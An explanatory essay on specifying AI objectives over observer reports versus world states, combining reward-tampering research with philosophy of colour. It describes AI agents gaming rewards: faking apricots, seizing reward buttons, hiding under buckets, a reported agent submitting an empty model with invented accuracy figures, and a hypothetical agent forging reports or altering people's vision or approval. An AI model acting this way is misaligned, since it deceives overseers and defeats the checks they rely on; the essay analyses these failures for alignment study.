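# Specifying AI objectives by observer reports or by world states

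## World states, sensor readings and reports

The objective of an AI system can refer to a state of the world, or to what some observer reports about that state. People usually don't notice the difference, because the report matches the state. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example of the difference in *Environmental goals*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI alignment. The designers want the system to put one apricot on a plate. The system receives video from a camera pointed at the room and a reward signal, which a human observer sends by pressing a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. As long as the button is pressed only when an apricot is there, a system that learns to bring about the press also learns to bring about the apricot. When the system finds another way to bring about the press, it can get the reward without putting an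 apricot on the plate.

### From the plate to the reward value

Several physical steps lie between the fruit and the reward. Light bounces off the apricot and enters the camera. The camera turns the light into pixel values and sends them down a cable to a screen. The human looks at the screen, judges that there is an apricot on the plate, and presses the button. A program registers the press and sets the reward to 1 instead of 0. (Arbital leaves open whether the human watches the plate itself or a screen. The screen makes the chain longer, and people who rate the behaviour of simulated robots do work from video.)

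The *world state* is how things are in the environment, whether or not anyone observes them. In this example, the apricot is on the plate. The *medium* is the light, camera, cable and screen that carry the signal from the world to the human. The *perceiver* is the human, who turns the signal into a verdict. The *report* is the recorded verdict, first as a button press and then as a reward value.

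Sensors always belong to the medium, and the perceiver is the human judge or the reward program that reads them. A camera with built-in software both senses and classifies, so its lens and pixels belong to the medium and its classifier belongs to the perceiver. The program that registers the button press also belongs to the perceiver, because it completes the verdict that the human began. The same rule applies when a language model writes code. The test script that runs the code and prints pass or fail is part of the medium, and the program that converts passes into reward is the perceiver.

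Developers build such chains because they often cannot measure what they want directly. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contrasts tasks with a directly available outcome, such as a win in a game or a successful formal proof, with complex real-world tasks, where developers may have only indirect measurements. For example, developers check whether a function passes its test cases when they care whether it always behaves as intended, or count the minutes users spend on a website when they care whether the users are satisfied.

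### What the agent receives

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook sets out its vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the learner and decision maker, and the *environment* is everything outside it. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a new input and a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action given what it has received. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the long run.

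Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment, not the agent. They treat the computation of its reward the same way, even when it happens inside the robot's body. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. They also require that the agent be unable to change the reward computation at will, because the reward defines the task.

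That is a condition on the model, and a real machine may not meet it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that an agent in a sandboxed simulator has no access to the specification of its task, whereas an agent in the real world might. In the real world, any specification has a physical form, such as a reward function stored on a computer or preferences in somebody's head. Yudkowsky's button is another, and it is in the room with the agent.

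The word "state" is also ambiguous, because the textbook uses it to cover sensor readings. In one of its examples, a learning system sets the temperature and stirring rate of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that produce a useful chemical. The "states" are likely to be readings from thermocouples and other sensors, perhaps filtered and delayed, together with symbols for the ingredients and the target chemical. The reward might be a running measure of how fast the chemical forms. The world state, in the sense that matters for the apricot, is the actual temperature and chemical in the vat. If a thermocouple slips out of the vat, it still produces readings, but they no longer measure the vat's temperature.

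An *observation* is what the agent gets to see of the world at one step, for instance one camera frame. It depends on the world state but leaves most of it out. Theorists model this situation as a *partially observed Markov decision process*, in which a hidden state $S_t$ changes in response to the agent's actions $A_t$ while the agent sees only an observation $O_t$:

$$O_t = O(S_t), \qquad A_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t).$$

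The left half makes the observation a function of the state. In the right half, the agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi$ that may use every past observation and action, but never $S_t$ itself. A real apricot and a good wax one can give exactly the same frame, in which case no computation on that frame alone can distinguish them. Earlier frames might, if they show the agent carrying the wax fruit to the table, which is one reason to let the policy depend on the whole history.

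*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) models a reward function that, like the agent, has no access to the hidden state and computes reward from an observation instead. That observation may come from the agent's camera or a separate one.

### Objectives over reports and objectives over states

A *report-based objective* is met when the right reading or report occurs, while a *state-based objective* is met when the world is in the right state. In the apricot example, the report-based objective is "the reward value is 1" and the state-based objective is "there is an apricot on the plate". *Sensor-based reward* is reward that a program or a person computes from sensor readings, with no direct access to the world state. These terms describe the criterion that designers set, which may differ from what a trained agent ends up pursuing.

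The two objectives disagree in two kinds of case. A loose camera cable can cause the report to miss an apricot that is on the plate, and a wax apricot can cause it to record a real one when there is none. The second kind of error is more dangerous. An agent rewarded according to the report loses reward when the cable is loose, so it has a motive to fix the cable, and errors of that kind tend to shrink as the agent improves. The wax apricot gains it reward, so its search for reward will tend to find errors of the second kind and keep them.

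A report-based objective can be appropriate, though. Someone who asks for a red wall may only want it to look red to people in daylight, and many philosophers define colour in roughly that way. But a convincing fake apricot would not satisfy someone who wants one to eat.

Arbital lists four ways in which the reward can arrive with no apricot on the plate:

- The agent makes a cheap fake apricot that fools the human observer.
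- The agent gains control of the physical button and presses it.
- The agent alters the link between the button and its own input, so that an untouched button registers as a press.
- The agent takes over the channel that delivers the reward and writes in the value directly.

With the fake apricot, every device still works and the human does an honest job, whereas taking over the reward channel makes the plate, the human and the button irrelevant. Arbital nevertheless treats all four cases as one problem. The designers intended only one effective way to cause the reward, but a more capable agent has more. An agent with few available actions may be able to cause the reward only through the fruit, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do with a wider range of actions. Arbital also sets up this point as a toy problem with variables. Arbital concludes that a reward button will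 not scale as a way of aligning sufficiently advanced agents with what their designers want.

### Tampering and badly written rewards

In all four cases the report is false, but an agent can also collect reward for the wrong thing when the report is true. Krakovna and colleagues use *specification gaming* for any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The bottom face really was high off the table, so the arm would have received the same reward even with a flawless sensor and an incorruptible judge.

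Another of their cases looks similar, but in this one the evaluator was wrong about the state of the world. A simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback to grasp an object, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it.

The Lego arm exploited a reward that the designers had measured correctly but specified badly. The height of a block's face is a fact about the world, so a state-based objective does not prevent this failure, because designers can still name the wrong state. The hovering hand, by contrast, interfered with the measurement. Everitt and Hutter make a similar distinction between *reward gaming*, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes reward, and *reward tampering*, in which it modifies the process. On their account, a tampering agent changes the objective to fit the world instead of changing the world to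 fit the objective.

Researchers did not always distinguish between the two. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments, each with a reward visible to the agent and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score counts net progress around the track. The agent can earn as much reward by stepping back and forth on one arrow tile as by sailing laps. In the tomato garden, each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, and the agent earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. If the agent goes to the cell that holds a bucket and puts the bucket over its head, it sees no dry tomatoes and collects the maximum reward while the plants wither.

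Leike and colleagues classed both cases as "reward gaming" and called the second a slightly different form, but the two need different remedies. The boat does enter every arrow tile that its reward counts, so a better formula, such as one that rewards net distance around the track, closes the loophole. The garden's designers already had the right quantity in mind, and a better definition of "watered" would not help as long as the reward depends on what the agent sees from under a bucket. A commenter on the copy of *Specification gaming* on the forum LessWrong described design and implementation as separate levels, noting that even a reward function that captured the task perfectly would still need an implementation that the agent does not tamper with.

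The bucket and the wax apricot are awkward cases for the distinction because the reward program runs exactly as written in both. Everitt and Hutter count tampering with the program's input as a form of reward tampering, but elsewhere in the same work they call it a variety of gaming. Their criterion, which is more helpful than these labels, is that input tampering occurs when the agent pushes the relation between the task-relevant features of the world and the program's input outside its intended range. Turning the camera a little stays within that range. They refer to task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph in front of its lens still works, faithfully showing whatever is in front of it. Normally, taking the apricot off the plate changes the picture. With a convincing wax apricot there, the picture shows an apricot whether or not a real one is present, so the fake counts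 as tampering even though every device works.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of the gridworlds, with prompts that gave the grid and the available actions but no goal. In the tomato garden, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points of visible reward against a hidden score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini's result is consistent with it using the bucket, but is poor evidence of intent to deceive, because nobody had told the model what the tomatoes were for.

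Their boat race results need even more caution. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, but its visible reward averaged only 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed the laps as intended, averaged 24.07. When Çağatan and Zhao explicitly told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, so a good part of that model's failure came from not knowing the task.

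Agents that use software tools offer more realistic cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts their exploits into six categories. One category, "tampering", covers only changes to the code or state that the evaluation depends on, such as an edit to the scoring script. Hardcoding answers to the visible test cases is a separate category, and so is exploiting a weak output parser or a proxy metric. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

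Those figures pool all six categories, so they are not rates of tampering, and Thaman sorts runs more by the agent's technique than by whether the reading was true. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman classes this as "sequence manipulation" because the agent skipped required steps. The agent did not touch the checker, but it supplied measurements of a model that did not exist, so the run belongs with the wax apricot, not the Lego block.

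## Properties defined by how things appear to observers

Looking red may be enough to make a wall red, but a piece of wax that looks like an apricot is not a fruit. Philosophers trying to explain this difference usually start with the distinction John Locke drew between two kinds of quality in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689).

### Locke's distinction

Locke's *primary qualities* are solidity, extension, figure (shape), motion or rest, and number. A body has some shape and size whatever anyone does to it, and half a lump of wax still has both. The *secondary qualities* include colours, sounds, tastes and smells. Locke wrote that in the objects these are only "powers to produce various sensations in us by their primary qualities". In *Color*, Cohen (2020) sets this passage beside similar ones from Galileo and Robert Boyle. The fine structure of a marigold's petals affects the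 light, which affects the eye and gives the person looking a sensation of yellow. On Locke's account, the yellow in the petals is their power to produce that sensation.

It is less clear whether the marigold stays yellow when nobody is looking. Galileo thought that colours were mere names for something in the perceiver, and that removing every living creature would abolish them. Locke also wrote that without eyes to see them, colours "vanish and cease". But a power usually remains when nothing sets it off. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers now call such a power a *disposition*. If yellow is a disposition, the marigold stays yellow in the dark, because, as Cohen points out, turning off the lights only stops a disposition from showing itself.

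### The dispositional schema

The modern version of Locke's idea has this form:

$$x \text{ is green} \iff x \text{ is disposed to look green to perceivers of kind } P \text{ in conditions } C.$$

Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, state it as an identity between the property green and this disposition. Philosophers call such properties and concepts *response-dependent*. Mark Johnston coined the term in a 1989 paper on dispositional theories of value, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*.

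$P$ specifies the perceiver. A tomato looks different to someone with red-green colour blindness, so $P$ has to state which perceivers count, usually people with normal colour vision. $C$ concerns the medium, mainly the light and the distance. A green car can look grey under the lamps of an underground car park, and a white patch looks green under a green spotlight. Neither appearance counts if $C$ requires daylight. The philosopher Crispin Wright specifies the light found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day.

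The remaining part is the response, which most authors describe by saying that the object looks green. Byrne and Hilbert call this version *non-reductive* because it uses the word "green" again. A *reductive* version describes the experience without any colour word, for instance as a sensation of a certain kind.

In *How to Speak of the Colors*, Johnston (1992) adds that none of the three parts can be a "whatever it takes" clause. If $C$ meant "whatever conditions let people detect green things", the schema would be trivially true, and so would a matching schema for squareness or for being an apricot.

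It is hard to choose $P$ without being arbitrary. Cohen reports that even among people with normal colour vision, the wavelength that looks pure green, with no trace of blue or yellow, varies between about 490 and 520 nanometres. The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that there is no objective basis for treating one of these people as the standard. Squares do not raise this problem, because geometry determines which things are square, and the standard observers are those who identify them correctly.

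Cohen answers by treating colour as relative to an observer and a setting. If a lump of coal looks grey to Jack in one setting and black to Jill in another, it is grey for Jack in his setting and black for Jill in hers. Ordinary speakers leave out the "for" because they assume eyes like their own and the usual light. On this view, the standard is still a convention, but only about how people talk.

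### Two-place and one-place words

Yudkowsky (2008), in *2-Place and 1-Place Words*, explains how a word can seem to name a plain feature of a thing when it depends on an observer too. An artist called Fred paints magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred assumes that the monster finds her sexy because she is sexy. But sexiness depends on two things, the admirer and the entity admired:

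$$\text{Sexiness}: \text{Admirer} \times \text{Entity} \to [0, \infty).$$

Fred's mistake is to treat this two-place function as a one-place function that takes only the entity.

Fixing Fred as the admirer, however, gives a one-place function, a fixed rule for scoring entities that Yudkowsky labels Sexiness_20934. The woman scores 5 on it. On the monster's rule, Sexiness_72546, she scores 0.01 and a slime mould scores 3. Fred and the monster can agree on all of these numbers, because each rule can be written out without mentioning whose rule it is. Programmers call fixing an argument in this way *currying*, after the mathematician Haskell Curry. For example, giving the two-place function "plus" only the number 2 returns a one-place function that adds 2 to any number.

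The same step works for colour. "Looks green" has places for a perceiver, a set of conditions and an object, and filling the first two leaves a property of objects:

$$\text{LooksGreen}(p, c, x) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Green}_{P,C}(x).$$

Grass can have this property in a field where nobody with normal colour vision has ever been. So even if colour depends on observers, an object need not lose its colour when they are absent. Whether it does depends on how the definition specifies $P$.

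### If everyone's eyes changed tomorrow

Suppose that everyone's eyes change tonight, so that grass looks red tomorrow although nothing has happened to the grass. Does it change colour? The answer depends on whether "standard perceivers" means whoever is standard at the time, or people with the eyes they have today. Write $P_t$ for the standard perceivers at time $t$, and $t_0$ for today. The two definitions are then:

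$$\textit{Plain:}\quad x \text{ is green at } t \iff x \text{ is disposed at } t \text{ to look green to } P_t.$$

$$\textit{Rigidified:}\quad x \text{ is green at } t \iff x \text{ is disposed at } t \text{ to look green to } P_{t_0}.$$

On the plain definition, the grass stops being green without changing in itself, much as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby. On the rigidified definition, the grass stays green and tomorrow's people see its colour wrongly. They could still change its colour by painting it red, because it would then look red to today's eyes, but they could not change it by changing themselves.

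Johnston's rigidified formula refers to standard perceivers "as they actually are" under standard conditions as they actually are. Johnston applies it to other possible worlds, where people might have had different eyes. If people's eyes changed tomorrow, the new eyes would be actual too, so the definition needs a date to cover that case.

Tomorrow's speakers might also rigidify "green" to their own date. The word would then name a different property, and they could truthfully say that grass is not "green" without contradicting anyone alive today. Yudkowsky makes the same point about water. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the clear liquid in the rivers is not H₂O but another substance, XYZ. XYZ is water on Twin Earth if "water" works like a function that takes a world and returns its clear liquid, but it is not water anywhere if "water" means what that function returned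 for our Earth.

Johnston also allows a relativised definition, on which grass is green for today's perceivers and red for tomorrow's, and there is no further question about its real colour. But many people would probably say that the grass only looked different, which favours the rigidified definition for colour. The plain definition suits some other properties better. Byrne and Hilbert note that nettle leaves are painful because they are disposed to cause pain in normal skin. If everyone's skin became immune to nettles, it would be odd to insist that the leaves were still as painful and people had just stopped noticing.

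### Masks, mimics and the chameleon

"Disposed to look green" seems to mean that an object would look green if a suitable perceiver looked at it in suitable conditions. Johnston shows with three cases that this is too simple, and pairs each with a similar case about fragility.

The first is a *mask*. A transparent object with a green surface may glow orange inside so strongly that the surface never looks green. The surface is still green, because it reflects the same light as other green surfaces. Similarly, a glass cup is still fragile even when packing inside it would keep it from breaking.

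In a *mimic*, an object appears to have a property it lacks because the appearance has the wrong cause. Johnston imagines green objects that look red because they send out a ray that acts directly on the viewer's visual cortex, but they are still not red. Similarly, a gold chalice is not fragile just because an angel has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it.

The third case is a shy chameleon that sits in the dark and is green. It senses when someone is about to look at it, and blushes red just before they do. If someone looked, it would look red, although it is green now. Johnston calls this *altering*. The viewer of a mask or a mimic gets the colour wrong, but the chameleon's viewer sees its colour correctly. It just isn't the colour the chameleon had before. Johnston adds that the human eye contains something similar. Rhodopsin, a pigment in the retina, is crimson in near darkness,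 and light bleaches it first to yellow and then to transparent, so good viewing conditions destroy the colour that an observer wanted to see. (It is not quite as shy as the chameleon, because very dim light leaves it crimson.)

Johnston repairs the analysis by defining the disposition by its basis in the object. A thing is disposed to look green if it has intrinsic features that would cause it to look green to the right perceivers in the right conditions, leaving aside masks, mimics and alterations. The chameleon's skin has such features even in the dark. Johnston admits that this definition is somewhat stipulative, and it requires a prior view of which causes belong to the object and which interfere from outside. Byrne and Hilbert mention another case, in which Medusa's face is yellow but kills anyone who looks at it before it can look yellow to them. Philosophers usually take this case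 as a further reason to reject the simple "would look" analysis rather than to reject dispositions.

Wright deals with the chameleon differently, by moving the viewing conditions to the front of the formula. Writing $\Rightarrow$ for "if it were the case that … then …", the two versions are:

$$\textit{Basic:}\quad x \text{ is green} \iff \big(C \text{ obtains} \Rightarrow S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is green}\big)$$

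$$\textit{Provisional:}\quad C \text{ obtains} \Rightarrow \big(x \text{ is green} \iff S \text{ judges that } x \text{ is green}\big)$$

The chameleon is a counterexample to the basic version, since it is green in the dark but people would judge it red in the light. It satisfies the provisional version, because once the lights are on it is red and people judge it red. But the provisional version doesn't cover its colour in the dark, where it is still green by Johnston's definition.

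### Whether judgements track a colour or determine it

Suppose that people in the best conditions judge a thing to be red exactly when it is red. They might be detecting a fact that holds anyway, or their judgements might make the thing red. Wright takes this contrast from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, where Socrates and Euthyphro agree that an act is pious if and only if the gods love it. Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it, and Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious. In Wright's terms, best judgements *determine* which things fall under a concept if they make those things fall under it, as in Euthyphro's view, and *track* those things if they only detect them, as in Socrates's view.

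Wright proposes four tests, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out using the provisional formula. Judgements determine a property only if the formula passes all of them:

- Anyone who has the concept can know that the formula is true by reflection alone.
- The formula describes the best conditions in real detail, with no "whatever it takes" clause.
- The description of those conditions does not presuppose any facts about the property in question.
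- Nothing else explains why the formula passes the first three tests.

Wright thinks red passes the test because anyone who understands "red" knows that things people judge red in good light, with normal eyes and proper attention, are red, and because good light and normal eyes are described without mentioning the object's colour.

Shape does not qualify as a property defined by how things appear to observers. A square table top can look like a trapezium from one side, so a good judge of shape has to look from several positions while the shape stays the same. Requiring the shape to stay the same already presupposes a fact about shape. Wright considers avoiding this by having several people look at once from different places, but a worse problem is that whether something is roughly square also depends on what a ruler and a protractor show. When looking and measuring disagree, the measurement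 takes precedence. Careful looking and careful measuring generally agree, but people learned this from experience and could not have worked it out from the concept of a square.

Pain shows why the last test is needed. People who judge that they are in pain are right, and this too can be known by reflection, but their judgement does not create the pain. They are aware of it in a way that leaves no room for error.

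Wright's case for colour is easiest to dispute on the last test. Philip Pettit, another defender of response-dependence, holds that people use their own sensations to fix which property "red" refers to, and that this property may be whatever causes those sensations in normal conditions. People could then know the formula by reflection even if redness were a physical feature of surfaces. So their being able to know it this way may show only how the word gets its meaning, not whether judgement makes things red.

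### The missing explanation

Socrates's side of the contrast has ordinary speech in its favour. As Allen (2007), in *The Mind-Independence of Colour*, puts the common view, we see a marigold as yellow because it is yellow. Johnston turned this "because" into an objection to response-dependent accounts, in work published a year after *How to Speak of the Colors*. The *missing-explanation argument* runs as follows:

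1. Suppose that anyone who grasps the concept can know that being yellow amounts to being disposed to look yellow to standard perceivers in standard conditions.
2. People accept, as a real explanation, that marigolds are disposed to look yellow to such perceivers because they are yellow.
3. By the first step, this explanation amounts to saying that marigolds are disposed to look yellow because they are disposed to look yellow, which explains nothing.
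4. So either people are wrong to accept the explanation, or their concept of yellow is not response-dependent.

The argument concerns the standing disposition, not a single occasion. If Ann saw a marigold as yellow at noon, saying that the flower is disposed to look yellow to normal people is informative because it rules out tinted glasses as the explanation. Johnston had already defended explanations of this kind in 1992. On that account, having the disposition means having some intrinsic feature that would cause the flower to look yellow, so citing the disposition at least places the cause in the flower.

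A defender of the schema can accept that the general explanation is empty and say that people are really pointing to the surface of the petals. Nobody is troubled that "nettles are painful" does not explain why nettles tend to hurt, since the irritants in the leaves explain it. But this reply concedes that everyday talk about colour is mistaken on a point that seemed secure. Another reply is that replacing a term with an equivalent one can spoil an explanation. "It behaves like water because it is H₂O" is informative, even though water is H₂O. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, whereas in the first step of Johnston's argument, anyone with the concept can know the equivalence.

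Cohen's theory avoids the problem by changing the definition slightly. Cohen defines red as the property that gives things the disposition to look red, whatever structure provides that disposition in a particular case, rather than as the disposition itself. Tomatoes are then disposed to look red because they are red, as people ordinarily say. Johnston went further and gave up the dispositional theory. Byrne and Hilbert report that on Johnston's later view colours are neither dispositions to affect minds nor physical properties.

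### Circularity and systematic error

The non-reductive schema explains being red as being disposed to look red. Boghossian and Velleman (1989), in *Colour as a Secondary Quality*, accept some circular explanations, such as that courage is a disposition to act courageously, which they consider true and even mildly informative. They object to this one because the circle runs through the content of experience. To see a fire engine as red would be to see it as disposed to look red, and therefore as disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on without end. Because the series never ends, nothing would make the experience one of red rather than blue, and a person could never see what colour anything is.

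Byrne and Hilbert reply that every step of the series describes the same property. If the mayor is the tallest person in town, someone who sees the mayor sees the tallest person in town, without a second act of seeing. Likewise, if red is the disposition, someone who sees the red of the fire engine sees the disposition. The reply works only if the colour does not have to look like a disposition to the person seeing it. Byrne and Hilbert accept this, and add that a theorist who insisted that it must look like one would be in serious trouble.

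But Boghossian and Velleman also argue that colours do not look like dispositions, and that this counts against the theory. When someone switches on a light in a dark room, the colours seem to have been there all along. If they looked like dispositions, they would seem to be activated by the light. After-images raise a related difficulty. The red spot that floats before the eyes after a camera flash has the same colour that fire hydrants appear to have. Yet nobody sees the spot as disposed to look red to other people, because nobody sees it as something that others could look at.

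Johnston agrees that steady colours don't look like relations to a viewer, but thinks some other colours do. The highlights on a polished surface and the shifting colours on the back of a compact disc visibly depend on the light and on where the viewer stands. For steady colours, Johnston gives up the belief that normal experience reveals the whole nature of a colour. Given psychophysics, that belief is incompatible with the belief that the colours of things cause our experiences of them, and Johnston thinks people can give up the first belief and still be talking about colours.

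Boghossian and Velleman conclude, more drastically, that every statement that an external object is coloured is strictly speaking false, because visual experience projects qualities of the visual field onto objects. They compare "the tomato is red" with "the sun rises", which is false but useful. They still think that some colour statements are better than others. How a thing looks in daylight helps people predict how it will look at dusk or under a lamp, whereas its look in the dark does not, because everything looks black then. This is a good reason for the convention of describing things by their daylight looks, and they suggest that the schema may state only this convention. It would then be a rule for when to *call* a thing red, and would not imply that anything is red.

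Johnston thinks that this kind of conclusion relies on too strict a meaning of the word "colour". Byrne and Hilbert illustrate his reply with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Under special relativity, no two distant events are simultaneous in quite the way people used to assume, but nobody concludes that no one has ever whistled while working, because some relation is close enough to the old idea of simultaneity to deserve the name. Johnston argues that dispositions to look coloured are likewise close enough to deserve the names of the colours. This seems a better response to discovering an error than rejecting every colour statement, but it does not show that dispositions deserve the names more than anything else does.

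### The case against dispositional accounts

Byrne and Hilbert focus on that gap. They grant that the non-reductive theory is coherent and might be true, but deny that anyone can establish it by reflecting on concepts or on ordinary experience. Descartes, Hume and Kant, at least on common readings, thought that material objects only seem coloured. This counts against philosophers who have called the theory obvious, because it is hard to believe that those three did not understand colour words.

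In their main argument, Byrne and Hilbert ask the reader to look at a canary, a taxi and a legal pad and attend to the property that all three appear to have. If any property is canary yellow, it is that one. Johnston shows that the disposition to look canary yellow fits most of what people believe about the colour, but he does not show that this disposition is the property they see on the canary. Byrne and Hilbert describe their argument as a challenge, not a refutation, and a dispositional theorist could still meet it.

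They object more strongly to the reductive version. They argue that it assumes people infer the colours of things from sensations those things cause, as someone with a stinging hand infers that there was a nettle in their pocket. If the pocket holds only fluff, nobody thinks that the fluff looked painful. But someone who looks into the pocket and sees something red sees an object that looks red, and can wonder whether it really is. When people attend to their experience of the object, they find its colour, and no separate sensation that could define "red" without using the word.

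### Colours as physical properties of surfaces

The main rival theory identifies colours with physical properties, such as a surface's *reflectance*, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. On this view grass keeps its colour when everyone's eyes change, even if the definition doesn't specify a date. The theory also supplies the missing explanation, since a marigold's reflectance helps to explain why it is disposed to look yellow. Byrne and Hilbert point out that the theory suits vision science, where researchers treat nerve-cell activity as carrying information about light and reflectance, not about dispositions to excite nerve cells.

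One difficulty for a theory that identifies colours with physical properties is that things of the same colour have little in common physically. A canary and a colour photograph of it both look canary yellow, for different physical reasons. The theory may have to define canary yellow as a disjunction of physical properties. Johnston does not think this settles the matter, because the dispositional theory also has to cover varied causes, which it does by referring to "some feature or other" that produces the look.

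Boghossian and Velleman object that people can tell just by looking whether two things appear to have the same colour. If apparent colours were types of reflectance, they argue, people would first have to investigate which reflectances cause which experiences. A physical theorist can answer as Byrne and Hilbert answered the regress, by saying that a person can see a property, and see that two things seem to share it, without knowing what it is in physical terms.

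Johnston's objection is harder to meet. Everyone knows, without laboratory results, that canary yellow is not a shade of blue. But if colours are physical properties, scientists might discover that the property behind canary yellow resembles the properties behind the blues as closely as those resemble one another. A theorist who holds that colours are physical properties can rule this out by definition, counting a property as canary yellow only if it stands in the right relations of similarity to the others. But then nobody can know by looking that a canary is yellow, because nobody can see whether the hidden properties resemble each other in the required way. The dispositional theorist can explain similarity more easily, by saying that teal resembles turquoise because they look similar.

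The two theories may be compatible. Byrne and Hilbert note that the non-reductive schema allows colours to be physical properties, if the disposition to look green turns out to be the same property as some physical feature of green things. Cutter (2015), in *Sensory Experience and the Sensible Qualities*, rejects both theories and argues that colours belong to external objects but are neither physical properties nor relations to perceivers. On this view, the tomato is as red as it looks, but Cutter still has to explain how its redness is related to its molecules and reflectance, and what the redness could cause that they do not already cause.

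## Three ways to satisfy an objective about appearances

On each of these accounts of colour, a different fact makes a wall blue. An AI agent with the instruction "make the wall blue" could therefore succeed in different ways, depending on which account its designers had in mind. Suppose the wall is white. A human viewer looks at it and types the name of its colour, and a program records the answer. The designers could word the objective in five ways:

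- (a) The recorded report is "blue".
- (b) The wall looks blue to the present viewer.
- (c) The wall is disposed to look blue to whoever has normal vision at the time, in whatever conditions are normal at the time.
- (d) The wall is disposed to look blue to people with normal vision as they actually are today, in today's normal conditions.
- (e) The wall's surface has a given reflectance, such as that of a particular blue paint.

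Wordings (c) and (d) are the plain and rigidified definitions, and (e) comes from the theory that colours are physical properties of surfaces. The philosophers who proposed these definitions were writing about colour, not AI, and the costs in the example are invented.

### Five wordings and five actions

The agent can change the world, the medium or the perceiver. Painting the wall changes the world and takes 10 units of effort. Putting a tinted filter in front of the viewer's eyes changes the medium and takes 2. The other actions change the perceiver. The agent can alter the viewer's colour vision so that white things look blue, which takes 4 units, or do the same to everyone, which takes 5,000. It can also forge the report by editing the recording program to store "blue" whatever the viewer types, which takes 1 unit.

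| Action | Part changed | Cost | (a) Report | (b) Present viewer | (c) Normal viewers at the time | (d) Today's normal viewers | (e) Reflectance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge the report | Perceiver | 1 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fit a tinted filter | Medium | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alter one viewer | Perceiver | 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paint the wall | World | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
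| Alter all viewers | Perceiver | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The filter fails under (c) and (d) because people do not normally look at walls through tinted glass. Altering one viewer fails under (c) because that person no longer has normal vision.

An agent that wants to spend as little effort as possible picks

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A_W} \text{cost}(a),$$

where $A_W$ is the set of actions that satisfy wording $W$. It forges the report under (a), fits the filter under (b), and paints the wall under (c), (d) and (e).

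Designers who use wording (a) can try to make the shortcuts harder. If they protect the recording program so well that forging takes 20 units of effort, the agent installs the filter instead. If they also ban filters, it alters the viewer's eyes. It paints only when every shortcut takes more than 10 units. Designers who use (d) or (e) don't need these protections because none of the shortcuts would satisfy the objective.

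Wording (c) seems as safe as (d) and (e) while there is one wall. But the cost of painting grows with the number of walls, and the cost of altering people's eyes does not. For $n$ walls, the agent under (c) pays

$$\min(10n,\; 5000),$$

so it stops painting once there are more than 500. With 1,000 walls, painting costs 10,000 and altering everyone costs 5,000, so it alters everyone. Under (d) and (e) it still paints. Someone who had tested the agent on a single wall would have seen it pick up a brush under all three wordings.

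The switch could come sooner if "normal" only means typical of the majority. Altering 1,250 people at 4 units each costs 5,000 units, but altering 626 of them would be enough. That costs 2,504 units, less than painting 251 walls.

The agent could also change the light. Maund (2024), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Color*, reports Edward Averill's argument that a change in normal observers or standard viewing conditions could make some yellow objects look red without any other physical change to the objects. Under (c), an agent that tinted every lamp and window in the world would change which conditions are normal. Wording (d) blocks both moves. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, also fixes the kind of sensation as the one people have when they look at ripe tomatoes.

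Altering everyone under (c) is also awkward because nobody's report is false afterwards. On the plain definition the walls really are blue, so an auditor who used that definition to check the reports against the facts would find nothing wrong. Most people would probably say that the designers had been cheated, but not every philosopher would agree that the walls had kept their colour. Yates considers an operation that swaps red and green for all normal observers, and does not share the common intuition that grass would stay green.

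Yates is less sure about moral value, where the response is approval. He quotes Simon Blackburn, who held that if everyone came to think maltreating animals was permissible, this would only mean that everyone had deteriorated. An agent whose objective is that people approve of its conduct can likewise improve its conduct or change what people approve of.

### Today's viewers and the surface itself

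In the table, the same action satisfies (d) and (e). Vallentyne's argument about wrongness in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives a reason to expect this. On a rigid account, one fixed set of dispositions determines which acts are wrong, and those dispositions respond to some underlying attribute of acts, such as failing to maximise happiness. Vallentyne concludes that wrongness on this account is that attribute. The responses only pick it out, just as the description "the liquid in our rivers" picks out H₂O.

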